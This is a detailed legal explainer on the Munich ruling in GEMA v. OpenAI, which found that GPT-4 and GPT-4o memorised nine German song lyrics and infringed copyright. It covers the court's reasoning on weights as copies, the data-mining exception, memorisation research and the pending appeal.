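# GEMA v. OpenAI: the Munich ruling on song lyrics in model weights

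## The lawsuit, the court's order and the appeal

*GEMA v. OpenAI* is a German copyright case about the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA, Germany's collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies because their chatbot, ChatGPT, produced those lyrics on request. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) decided largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics, and that these copies and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. OpenAI has appealed, so the judgment is not final. The full text is public in German as LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) ("Unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model").

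### The parties and the lyrics

GEMA is a collecting society that licenses and enforces rights for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, according to Briefly's news report *German court rules against OpenAI in music copyright case*. The published judgment leaves out the defendants' names, but the law firm Hogan Lovells identifies them as OpenAI Ireland Ltd and OpenAI LLC in its case overview, *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The Irish company has offered ChatGPT in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023. The American company ran the service before that, from its launch on 30 November 2022, and still offers the iPhone and iPad app. The servers are in several places in the Economic Area, including one in Germany. The court applied German law to both companies because GEMA sought protection for German territory.

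The nine lyrics are "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach; "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer; "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer; "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey; "Junge" by Jan Vetter; and "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski. In late 2024 GEMA signed special agreements with the lyricists and their publishers. The lyricists granted GEMA the exclusive right to use the texts in AI systems, both for training and in outputs, and authorised it to sue over distorted versions. OpenAI argued that the agreements were unclear and the chain of rights was incomplete. The court found the agreements valid and let GEMA sue on all its claims.

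The case centres on the reproduction right, the author's exclusive right to make copies. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act sets out this right and implements Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. An MP3 file qualifies even though people need a device to hear it. GEMA also relied on the right of making available to the public, which covers offering a work so that people can access it when and where they choose.

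Whether a language model can hold a copy in this sense depends on how it produces text. Before training, software splits the training texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a number. Training then adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine what it generates. The developer later adjusts them further using sample questions, model answers and human ratings. When a user types a question (a prompt), the model calculates probabilities for the next token, the system selects one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The selection is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. But if a text occurred many times in the training data, the sequence of likely tokens can be the text itself. Memorisation is the state of a model that allows this, and regurgitation is the resulting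 output.

OpenAI did not dispute that all nine lyrics were in its models' training data, so GEMA did not have to prove what that undisclosed data contained. GEMA still had to show that the lyrics could be extracted from the models.

### How GEMA questioned ChatGPT

GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot short, ordinary questions. For each song they used some of "What are the lyrics of [title]?", "Who wrote the lyrics?", "What is the chorus of [title]?" and requests for the first and second verses. Working from several accounts, they used the chatbot with GPT-4 and also custom agents built on GPT-4o, which are versions of the chatbot that a paying user can configure. They switched web search off in the custom agents, and the chatbot did not search the web in any of these exchanges, so the answers had to come from the model, not from a lyrics website.

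The lawyers also set up each custom agent as a lyrics expert. A note in its settings described it as knowing all lyrics that artists had written and able to reproduce them correctly and completely. In another series of tests, they asked for a song's guitar chords and, if only the chords appeared, then asked for the lyrics too.

ChatGPT returned altered versions of all nine texts. It reproduced large parts of "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". For the other four songs, genuine passages stood next to invented lines:

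- The 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" was correct to the word, but the verse that followed was made up.
- The answer for "Männer" contained the first four lines, 15 words in German, along with invented text.
- "Über den Wolken" came with its entire first verse and chorus, again mixed with invention.
- The chorus of "Es schneit" was correct apart from punctuation and the spelling of one word, while the verses were not the song's.

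OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by steering the agents with the expert role. It also argued that almost all the answers were hallucinations, meaning false or invented output, rather than regurgitated training data. The expert role is the part of the test most open to challenge, since it pushed the agents towards giving a full text. But neither the settings nor the questions contained any line of the lyrics, and the tests with GPT-4 did not depend on a custom agent. The court did not find provocation plausible, because it considered the questions very simple.

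### From the first letter to the judgment

GEMA had written to OpenAI's parent company on 19 December 2023 that it reserved its repertoire against text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. It sent the two defendants a formal warning letter on 6 November 2024. CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, another law firm's summary, dates the claim to 13 November 2024. The court kept parts of the case file confidential under secrecy orders issued in June and September 2025, and GEMA asked it to lift the secrecy. The court heard the parties on 29 September 2025, and Klos (2025) covered the hearing for the legal trade press. GEMA revised its claims shortly before and during that hearing, after indications from the judges.

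Before the judgment, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4, one of the two models at issue, from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, and it presented GPT-5 on 7 August. There were still grounds for an injunction, because under German law a past infringement creates a presumption that the infringer will repeat it. Only a serious, unconditional undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption, and OpenAI had not given one.

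### What the court ordered

The injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models without GEMA's consent, as happened in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also bars OpenAI from reproducing them or making them available to the public in a chatbot's outputs, including in altered form. The court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each breach, and it can order detention of up to six months. The ban covers only these nine lyrics, not the rest of GEMA's repertoire. It does not directly order OpenAI to shut down a model, although OpenAI argued that complying might require this.

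OpenAI must also disclose how many infringing acts it committed, how extensive they were and what revenue it made from them. The Irish company must account for the period since 14 December 2023 and the American company for the period since 30 November 2022. GEMA needs these figures to calculate its damages. The court declared OpenAI liable for all loss, past and future, but did not fix a sum. The report in Briefly that the court ordered compensation needs this qualification.

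Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the operative part at OpenAI's expense, as a quarter-page notice in the weekend edition of the national newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The court justified this by the wider interest of the case, which it said concerns every author whose works have been used to train models. OpenAI must also pay €4,620.70 towards GEMA's lawyers' fees for the warning letter, plus interest. GEMA bears 20 per cent of the costs of the lawsuit and OpenAI 80 per cent.

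### The claim that failed

GEMA lost on one point, its claim that OpenAI should be barred from presenting the altered lyrics as the work of the original lyricists. It based this claim on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution and which protects against false attribution, among other things.

The personality rights claim failed on the facts for two songs, because ChatGPT had credited "36 Grad" to the band 2raumwohnung and "Junge" to the band Die Ärzte rather than to the lyricists. For the other seven, the claim failed because the right of personality protects authors who are credited with someone else's work, while altered versions of an author's own work fall under copyright law's rule against distortion. The outputs infringed copyright because the original lyrics were still recognisable in them, and for the same reason they were not someone else's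 texts.

LG München I added that naming lyricists as authors concerns their professional life, where the right of personality gives limited protection. Only grave effects, such as stigmatisation or social exclusion, would have violated that right. The court also rejected GEMA's fallback argument, which relied on the author's right to decide how a work names its author. Because OpenAI may not use the altered texts at all, the court saw no room for a separate ban on the names attached to them. It did not decide whether the alterations were a distortion under copyright law.

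### OpenAI's objections to an injunction

OpenAI argued that even if it had infringed copyright, the court should not grant an injunction, or at least not one with immediate effect. It first argued that GEMA was abusing its rights by picking a small sample of its repertoire to obtain a vaguely worded ban, which it would then use to impose an unacceptable licence model. A collecting society must license on reasonable terms, and OpenAI argued that GEMA had no genuine interest in prohibiting anything.

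GEMA told the court that its published "licence model for generative artificial intelligence" concerned musical songs, not the lyrics in dispute, and that it did not intend to impose any particular licence. The court accepted this. It also rejected the more general point about collecting societies, because GEMA's statutory task of looking after its members' rights collectively gives it an interest in stopping unlicensed use as well as in selling licences. This reasoning is convincing as far as it goes, though an injunction plainly strengthens GEMA's position in any later negotiation over fees.

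OpenAI's second argument was proportionality. If the ban had an uncertain reach, it might have to withdraw its service from Germany altogether. That would harm users in education, science and business over what it called an entirely minor aspect of the service, when anyone could find the same lyrics free of charge elsewhere on the internet. German patent law expressly allows a court to refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. The Copyright Act contains such a limit for claims to destruction or recall, but not for injunctions. The court left open whether a similar limit applies to them, because it did not find the conditions met in any case:

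- An injunction always brings hardship, and OpenAI had not shown any special hardship.
- The interests of third parties count only indirectly, and other companies offer the same kind of technology.
- OpenAI could take a licence.
- No principle of German or EU law allows a company to exploit a work without consent because somebody else has already done so.

OpenAI also asked for a transition period of at least six months. The court refused because OpenAI had known of the infringements at least since the warning letter of 6 November 2024, more than a year earlier. OpenAI itself said that training a new model takes six months. The court did not consider at this point whether a new model would be free of lyrics that appear on many websites. OpenAI had argued that nobody can yet make a trained model "unlearn" a particular text. GEMA suggested training on data from which duplicates had really been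 removed, or licensing the content.

Finally, OpenAI wanted the option of paying compensation instead of obeying a ban. Section 100 of the Copyright Act allows this for an infringer who acted without intent or negligence and would otherwise suffer disproportionate harm. The court found OpenAI at least negligent. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) had shown that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-2, could reproduce passages from its training data. OpenAI had confirmed the matches, and one of the paper's authors worked there at the time. Researchers who extracted training data from GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 also told OpenAI before publishing. The court conceded that no supreme court had settled the law and that legal scholars had no clearly prevailing view. But OpenAI had not argued that it took legal advice, or that it had no reason to expect a court to decide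 against it.

### Enforcement before the appeal

In Germany, the winner of a first-instance case can often enforce the judgment while an appeal is pending, provided it deposits security to cover the other side's losses if the appeal succeeds. The court set GEMA's security at €200,000 for each of the two parts of the injunction (€400,000 in total) and €40,000 for the disclosure of uses and revenue.

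OpenAI had asked for security comparable in size to its German earnings. It expected to lose profit for about 18 months until the appeal hearing, plus the time the appeal court would need to decide. The court thought that six months at most could count, because OpenAI had a duty to limit its losses and could train a new model in that time. It found OpenAI's figures insufficient even for six months, because OpenAI had put forward a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions without explaining whether it had deducted the costs it would save, and had offered no evidence.

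The modest sum gives GEMA considerable leverage, but it is unclear whether GEMA has used that leverage. As of early December 2026, there were no known reports of a deposit or enforcement.

### Reactions and the appeal

Before the judgment, GEMA had presented the lawsuit as a matter of payment, saying that OpenAI earned more than two billion dollars a year while the people whose songs it used had received nothing. It listed Grönemeyer, Bach, Zuckowski, Mey and the four writers of "36 Grad" among the suit's supporters. GEMA welcomed the ruling, as Music Week's *GEMA welcomes German court ruling on ChatGPT copyright case* reported. OpenAI said that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps. It also said that it respected creators' rights and was having "productive conversations" with many organisations.

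GEMA challenged the copies of lyrics inside the finished models and in their outputs. The copying done to assemble a training collection was not in dispute, so the judgment is narrower than trade papers suggested when they reported that OpenAI should have licensed the lyrics before training on them. Trade papers also treated the case as a first, and Music Business Worldwide's *GEMA wins landmark ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT’s use of song lyrics* described it as the first time a European court had ruled for creators whose works generative AI had used.

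OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court under the number 6 U 3662/25 e. Bavaria's official law database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), lists no date for an appeal decision. When the lower court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, the German music site laut.de noted in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the OpenAI appeal was still under way. As of early December 2026, no hearing, stay or decision was known. If OpenAI's estimate of 18 months holds, a hearing would take place around May 2027.

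The appeal may also take the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU copyright law. GEMA had already asked the regional court in June 2025 to refer questions to the Court of Justice, because it feared that a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, described the technology too imprecisely. The regional court had discretion as a court of first instance and declined. It had no doubts about how to interpret the rights of reproduction and making available, and it trusted the Court of Justice to grasp the core of the problem from the Hungarian case. MME considers a later referral possible on whether, and how far, memorising protected works infringes copyright.

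## Whether lyrics held in a model's weights are a copy

GEMA challenged the models themselves as well as ChatGPT's answers, so the court had to distinguish memorisation from regurgitation. A model that has memorised a text has still memorised it even if nobody asks for the text. If memorised lyrics amount to a copy in the model, filtering them out of ChatGPT's answers would not cure that infringement. OpenAI rejected the distinction, arguing that researchers use "memorisation" only for a model's ability to generate text identical to its training text, and that this is ultimately just regurgitation.

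### From ChatGPT's answers to the weights

LG München I reached its conclusion in five steps:

1. The nine lyrics were in the training data.
2. Short questions that gave little more than a song's title returned the lyrics in recognisable form.
3. The lyrics are too long and complex for chance to explain the match.
4. Training must therefore have fixed the lyrics in the weights.
5. A physical fixation is a reproduction if technical means can make the work perceptible, so the models contain copies.

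The court drew on computer science for the general idea that models can memorise training data. Among other works, it cited Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor. *The Files Are in the Computer* describes regurgitation as a symptom of memorisation in the model. Researchers who do not know the training data can look for memorisation by measuring the probability a model assigns to its output. Here the training data were known, and the court considered it sufficient to compare the lyrics with the model's answers.

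OpenAI replied that no weight or group of weights represents a particular sequence of words, such as a lyric. It said the weights reflect relationships and patterns learned from all the training data together, with each text contributing to their values. OpenAI argued that with every earlier technology, one could identify the data that embodied a work, even if the data were fragmented. It also said that probabilities do not exist in the model and arise only when it processes a prompt, so nobody can know an answer before the model generates it.

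OpenAI also disputed the evidence. It dismissed most of the answers as hallucinations and argued that GEMA's screenshots showed inconsistent results. GEMA had argued that a system that takes in a text and later returns it has typically stored it. OpenAI denied that any such rule of experience exists.

The argument about probabilities is weaker than it appears. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) separates the model from the decoding procedure, which is the rule for selecting each token. After training, the weights determine the probabilities for any given prompt, apart from small effects of hardware and settings. Most of the variation between answers comes from how tokens are selected. The model needs a prompt to produce the probabilities, but their values depend on what it learned in training.

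### OpenAI's 13-question riddle

To show that users can provoke an output, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks. The chatbot had to join their one-word answers into a sentence. One task asked for a synonym for "without breath", and another asked for the result of six times six. A third asked for the abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, BIS, which is also the German word for "until". The surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, Manuel Neuer, supplied the German word for "new".

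The result, in translation, was "breathless through the night 36 degrees until a new day awakes no fan". It combines the first two lines of the chorus of "Atemlos" with words from the chorus of "36 Grad". (The court attributed those words to the third and fourth lines of "36 Grad", but in its own quotation of the chorus they all come from the third.)

The court agreed that users can provoke outputs, but it thought the riddle supported GEMA. OpenAI had needed 13 tasks, each dictating a word and leading away from the meaning of the songs, while GEMA had only named a song and asked for its text. This comparison makes it hard to believe that GEMA's questions supplied the lyrics, but it does not show how much of each lyric the weights contain.

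### How a model can hold a text as probabilities

A model that has memorised a text assigns a high probability to each correct next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that sampling from the model will reproduce the whole text exactly.

The table shows this for an imaginary verse of 100 tokens, with the same probability at every step. The figures are illustrative and were not measured on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

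| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the exact verse | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | about 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | about 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | about 170 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | about 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | about 10³⁰ |

Small differences in the probability of each token determine whether a verse appears in every third answer or practically never. The frequency also depends on how the software selects tokens, which makes it hard to define a copy by how often the verse appears. If the correct token has a probability just above 0.5 at each step, it is always the most likely one. Software that always picks the most likely token would then return the verse in full every time, while software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would practically never return it. OpenAI said that its chatbot does not always pick the most likely token,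 because doing so can trap a model in repetitive loops. GEMA replied that users could come close to this behavior by changing a setting.

The court set no threshold for how often a model must reproduce a text. It required only that the model could use statistical information from training to generate probable token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. The texts in the top rows of the table easily meet that test, but it gives little guidance for a text that emerges once in 170 attempts, or once in 38,000.

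### Altered lyrics and "complete" adoption

The court's definition of memorisation fits the evidence poorly. Paragraph 169 of the judgment requires a complete adoption of the training data in the trained weights. Yet ChatGPT altered all nine lyrics, and for four songs it mixed genuine passages with invented ones.

GEMA argued that the models contain the lyrics complete and unchanged. It said that a model always calculates the same probabilities for the same input, and that changes to the lyrics come afterwards from random token selection, which OpenAI chose to use and could switch off. OpenAI denied that its technology has a separate selection stage after the model.

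Small errors, such as the altered spelling in the chorus of "Es schneit", are compatible with strong memorisation, which supports GEMA's case to some extent. If a model had a 0.99 probability of producing each token correctly, a 100-token verse would contain one wrong token on average, and 63 per cent of answers would contain at least one.

Invented verses are harder to explain by randomness. GEMA itself said that memorised passages have token probabilities close to 100 per cent, so randomness mainly affects the chatbot's introductory and closing remarks. If so, it should rarely replace an entire verse. For "36 Grad", a simpler explanation is that the model had memorised the chorus well and the verse poorly or not at all. Measuring token probabilities could have tested this, and according to the judgment, OpenAI's programming interface can return them. The court cites no such figures for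 the nine songs in its reasoning on memorisation.

The argument from length is also stronger for "Atemlos", where ChatGPT returned large parts of the text, than for "Männer", where the genuine passage has only 15 words, including the four-word title. Coincidence is still unlikely for "Männer", because a model that gave each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5 would produce that exact sequence about once in a million attempts. But a match of that length proves only that the model held those lines.

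GEMA may not need to show that the models contain the complete lyrics, because the reproduction right covers parts of a work. OpenAI had disputed that short fragments qualify for protection, but when the court examined ChatGPT's answers, it found that even the short passages were original enough. It pointed to the rhymes and repetition in the chorus of "36 Grad" and to the chorus's reversal of the saying that life is hard. It also found an original contrast between outward strength and inner fragility in "Männer". An appeal court could reject the finding that the lyrics were adopted in full and still find copies of these passages in the models.

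Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition would have suited the evidence better. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model. GEMA would then not have to show that the model retained a whole lyric.

### Why the court treated the weights as a reproduction

Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive defines reproduction broadly, covering direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies, by any means and in any form. The Court of Justice has applied it even to fleeting fragments of works in the memory of a satellite decoder. LG München I concluded that the technology used to fix a work does not matter and that probability values can be enough. It therefore did not decide how memorisation works in detail. The result was the same whether the model was said to store the lyrics or, in OpenAI's words,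 to reflect what it has learned.

The court used the example of an MP3 file to show that a copy may discard information. MP3 compression removes parts of a recording that people cannot hear, but the file still counts as a reproduction. The comparison answers the objection that the weights hold a lyric in a very different form. It is less helpful on the randomness of a chatbot's output, which may include a lyric in one answer and not in the next, whereas an MP3 file, as Lemley and Cooper point out, produces the same sound each time.

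OpenAI objected that no identifiable data set holds a lyric. The court responded with a comparison to progressive JPEG files, which build up a picture in several passes, from coarse to fine, so that the information about any one area is scattered through the file. It took the comparison from an article by the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch and the computer scientist Rainer Böhme. The comparison shows that scattered data can still embody a work. But all the data in a JPEG file belong to one picture, whereas a model uses the same weights for every text it generates, so nobody can delete "Bochum" from a model the way they would delete a file.

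LG München I held that a copy does not have to be separable. Some scholars had inferred such a requirement from Court of Justice rulings, including one that denied copyright protection to the taste of a spreadable cheese because taste is too subjective and variable for anyone to identify precisely. LG München I read that ruling as addressing what counts as a work, with no bearing on how a copy must be stored. This reading is persuasive, since nobody doubted what the nine lyrics were.

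The remaining requirement was that people can perceive the work, at least indirectly. The court considered this met because simple questions to a chatbot had made the lyrics readable on a screen. It added that a copy may exist even if retrieving it is difficult or requires full access to the weights, although it acknowledged a contrary view in a leading legal commentary.

OpenAI also wanted the court to require repeatable playback, a phrase from section 16(2) of the Copyright Act. The court replied that the legislature had added this provision in 1965 to make clear that the reproduction right covered records, tapes and films, not to narrow it. In any case, GEMA's further tests had produced more outputs for all nine songs.

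### What researchers have extracted from other models

OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot examine them directly. Researchers can examine open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers had used for training.

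The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They moved ten characters forward and repeated the test through the whole book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. For one *Gatsby* quotation, the probability was 35.2 per cent with the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, so a user would need about three attempts on average to extract it.

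By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues generated nearly the whole book using a method with no randomness. The result was a 99.2 per cent match with the original. A similar attempt on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, produced a different story.

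The researchers also tested whether chance could explain such matches, using comparable books that the models could not have seen, such as sequels published after training. For these books, the probability of an exact continuation was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶, far below the 0.1 per cent threshold. This supports the court's view that chance does not produce long exact matches. It also shows that a work's presence in the training data is not enough to prove memorisation, so GEMA was right to test each song. The experiments are not direct evidence about OpenAI's models, and they used models that continue a text rather than chatbots that answer questions.

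### From extraction to a legal copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy, in the sense used by copyright law, of whatever it has memorised. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) reject that conclusion in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They accept that weights contain information about training texts, but argue that copyright has focused on whether a work can be retrieved. Standard software can reproduce a work from a PDF or MP3 file. An encrypted PDF contains the same information, but they doubt that it is a copy if nobody has the key. They also point to studies that use software to reconstruct images from brain scans. The scans contain information about what a person saw, but the software fills in gaps using information it already contains about images, and they say nobody would conclude that the brain holds a copy.

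Lemley and Cooper answer that the comparison with brain scans fails because a language model generates the extracted text itself, without a second system to fill the gaps. A prompt affects whether the model outputs memorised text, but not whether training put that text in the model.

Haviv and colleagues make a stronger objection, that extracting a text can require already knowing part of it. The book researchers prompted the models with passages from the same books they were trying to extract. This objection has less force against GEMA, whose lawyers supplied song titles but no verses. The lyrics were also unlike an encrypted file without a key, because ordinary questions to a public chatbot were enough to retrieve them.

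Lemley and Cooper take a middle position, although Cooper also co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases.) They expect US courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. On that view, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, but there is no sign that it contains one of *Sandman Slim*. If a text appears only after hundreds or thousands of varying attempts, they think the model probably holds ingredients for a copy rather than the copy itself. Otherwise, they argue, one might have to say that the model also contains every other text it could generate. They concede that this argument is less clear if the memorised text is far more probable than any single alternative.

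GEMA's best examples would probably meet this test, since simple questions retrieved large parts of five songs. The two approaches differ on texts that are hard to extract, because the Munich court said that difficulty does not rule out a copy. The difference comes partly from the statutes, since US law requires fixation for more than a transitory period, while EU law expressly includes temporary copies.

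### The English ruling in Getty Images v. Stability AI

The High Court in London reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the judgment states that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them.

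Stability AI's former chief executive said that the company had compressed two billion images, about 100 terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves an average of one or two bytes per image, which makes a complete archive implausible. The model could still have memorised particular images, especially those that occur many times in the training data. But Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because its training had involved copying Getty's pictures, not because the weights stored them. GEMA, by contrast, had outputs containing recognisable parts of nine identified works.

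The two courts therefore disagreed less about the law of copies than the results suggest. The Munich court found that the models contained the works, while the model in the English case, on the evidence before that court, never had. In December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a term in the British statute that was not at issue in Munich.

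## Whether the data-mining exception or the user's prompt excuses OpenAI

Copying a protected work is lawful if the rightholder has agreed to it or a statutory exception permits it. OpenAI relied mainly on the text-and-data-mining exception in section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (the DSM Directive). It also argued that the user who typed the prompt had made the copies of the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

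### What the exception permits

Section 44b defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital works to gain information, in particular about patterns, trends and correlations. It allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose without payment, unless the rightholder has reserved that right.

LG München I distinguished three phases, following legal scholarship and an earlier ruling from Hamburg:

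1. **Building the training corpus:** the developer collects texts and converts them into a machine-readable format.
2. **Training the model:** software analyses the texts and adjusts the weights.
3. **Using the model:** people enter prompts and receive outputs.

The analysis needs no permission, because copyright does not protect the information in a work. But preparing for the analysis can involve copying whole works, and the exception permits those copies. The court explained that authors receive no payment for these copies because copies that serve only automated analysis do not harm the authors' interest in exploiting their works.

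GEMA doubted that the exception applied to AI models at all. The court disagreed, noting that the directive's recitals mention the development of new technologies and that the German legislature named machine learning. The exception can therefore cover copies made for a training corpus. But GEMA had not challenged those copies, so this part of the reasoning did not affect the result.

The dispute concerned the lyrics that remained in the weights after training. In the court's view, a developer may transfer information about syntax, common terms and typical word choice into a model. Memorised lyrics go beyond such information, and keeping them in the model serves no further analysis, so the data-mining exception did not cover them.

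### OpenAI's argument from the purpose of the exception

OpenAI replied that if the legislature wanted the exception to cover AI training, it must also have meant to cover any copies that training produces. It cited a European Commission paper of April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, as evidence that lawmakers knew about the mass use of data for training. It argued that the exception could hardly promote new technology if it allowed training but not its results. OpenAI also compared a model's analysis of texts to a person's enjoyment of a work, which copyright does not restrict.

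The court accepted that lawmakers knew about AI training but rejected the conclusion OpenAI drew from this. Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of" text and data mining. OpenAI said that its models were not designed to reproduce training data, so by its own account it had not made these copies for analysis or for any other purpose. The court noted that the recitals also call for a high level of copyright protection.

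The court also refused to extend the data-mining exception by analogy. The exception rests on an assumption in the directive's recitals that it does rightholders only minimal harm, but a lasting copy in a model interferes with the exploitation of the work. Extending it would leave authors unpaid for that harm, even though the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the companies that operate the models.

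The court's reading of "for the purposes of" is the more natural one, since an accidental by-product of an analysis is not made for the analysis. But it creates a practical problem for developers, who cannot simply delete the memorised lyrics and keep the permitted information.

### How much training the ruling affects

In paragraph 209, the court said much more broadly that training on protected works falls outside the data-mining exception if current technology cannot prevent memorisation. It noted that experts are discussing a new exception with payment for authors, but said that this is not current law.

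A literal reading of paragraph 209 could remove most training of large language models on protected texts from the exception. Both sides accepted that researchers had found no way to completely stop models from generating training text. On that reading, the exception would cover little of the AI training that the court had just said it was meant to cover.

A narrower reading fits the rest of the judgment better. The statement is conditional, and the court did not find that the condition was met. It only had to decide on nine lyrics that it considered memorised. GEMA put the share of memorised training data at 1 per cent or more, and experiments by Cooper and colleagues on open-weight models suggest that memorisation varies greatly from work to work. If only memorised works fall outside the exception, most training could continue without a licence. Developers would still face a risk, because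 they cannot be sure in advance which works a model will memorise, but they can reduce it by removing duplicates from the training data.

The court therefore did not ban all unlicensed training, although some reports suggested it had. The version in Bavaria's legal database may have added to the confusion, because its fourth headnote, written by editors, states that the exception does not cover copies made in training the model. Under paragraph 193 of the ruling, however, the exception applies to training in principle, but not to copies of works that remain in the model.

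The judgment is also compatible with the Hamburg Regional Court's LAION ruling of September 2024, because that case was about building a dataset and GEMA's was about finished models. The Munich court took its division into phases from the Hamburg ruling. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued the association LAION for using his pictures to create datasets for AI training. According to the law firm REVERA, the Hamburg court dismissed the claim under a separate exception for non-commercial scientific research and left open whether the general exception applied. The Munich court discussed datasets only in passing, but its view was more favourable to commercial developers than the Hamburg court's.

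### GEMA's reservation of rights

GEMA also argued that it had opted out of data mining. In May 2022 it changed its standard contract so that its members authorised it to declare a reservation of rights. It put a reservation on its website, and its 2023 terms for online music required licensees to declare one. Since 2024 the notice has appeared on the website's legal information page as well.

OpenAI replied that this notice came too late, that GEMA had no authority to issue it and that machines could not read it. It also said that it had respected robots.txt files, which list the pages on a website that automated crawlers should avoid. According to OpenAI, each of the nine lyrics came from a site that had no such file or did not exclude CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a large free collection of web data.

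GEMA considered robots.txt unsuitable because it can block directories and web addresses, but not a particular song or kind of use. It also argued that authors cannot object to a use they do not know about, since AI companies do not tell them and OpenAI treats its training data as a trade secret. GEMA wanted OpenAI to prove for every source that there was no valid reservation. OpenAI said it could not reasonably be expected to list them all. For the copies OpenAI did name, GEMA submitted screenshots that it said showed reservations on most of the sites.

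The court did not decide this dispute and did not need to. A reservation matters only for copies that the exception would otherwise permit, so an author who has never opted out can still object to a memorised copy. The question would matter if the appeal court held that the exception covers such copies, or in a lawsuit over building a training corpus.

### Research, incidental use and consent

OpenAI argued that it was a research organisation because its parent company was founded as a non-profit and conducts research. The research exception in section 60d of the Copyright Act can cover an organisation with commercial aims, but only if it reinvests all its profits in research or works under a state-recognised mandate in the public interest. OpenAI had not claimed to do either.

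OpenAI also relied on the exception for incidental use, arguing that the lyrics were an insignificant part of its vast training data. The court rejected this because the exception requires a main work, and OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as one. This is one of the weaker points in the judgment. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, points out that the InfoSoc Directive refers to including a work in "other material", not in another work. The French and German versions are equally broad. Even under this broader wording, OpenAI would have had to show that lyrics are incidental in a model that returns them on request.

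OpenAI's last defence was implied consent. Under German case law, people who put a work online without restrictions accept customary uses, such as thumbnails in an image search. OpenAI argued that training large language models had been a customary use since 2018. GEMA denied that the rightholders had put the lyrics online freely, and the court held that authors did not have to expect such training in any case. They had even less reason to expect copies in the models, since OpenAI itself called regurgitation a "rare bug". Accepting implied consent would also have undermined the limits of the data-mining exception.

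### Why ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright

LG München I found that the answers created new reproductions outside the models, in the working memory of users' devices and on OpenAI's servers, which store the chat history. The original lyrics remained recognisable despite the invented lines. OpenAI described each answer as an original creation by a machine. Copyright does not prevent two people from independently writing the same text, but the court did not consider the answers independent, because the model had been trained on the lyrics.

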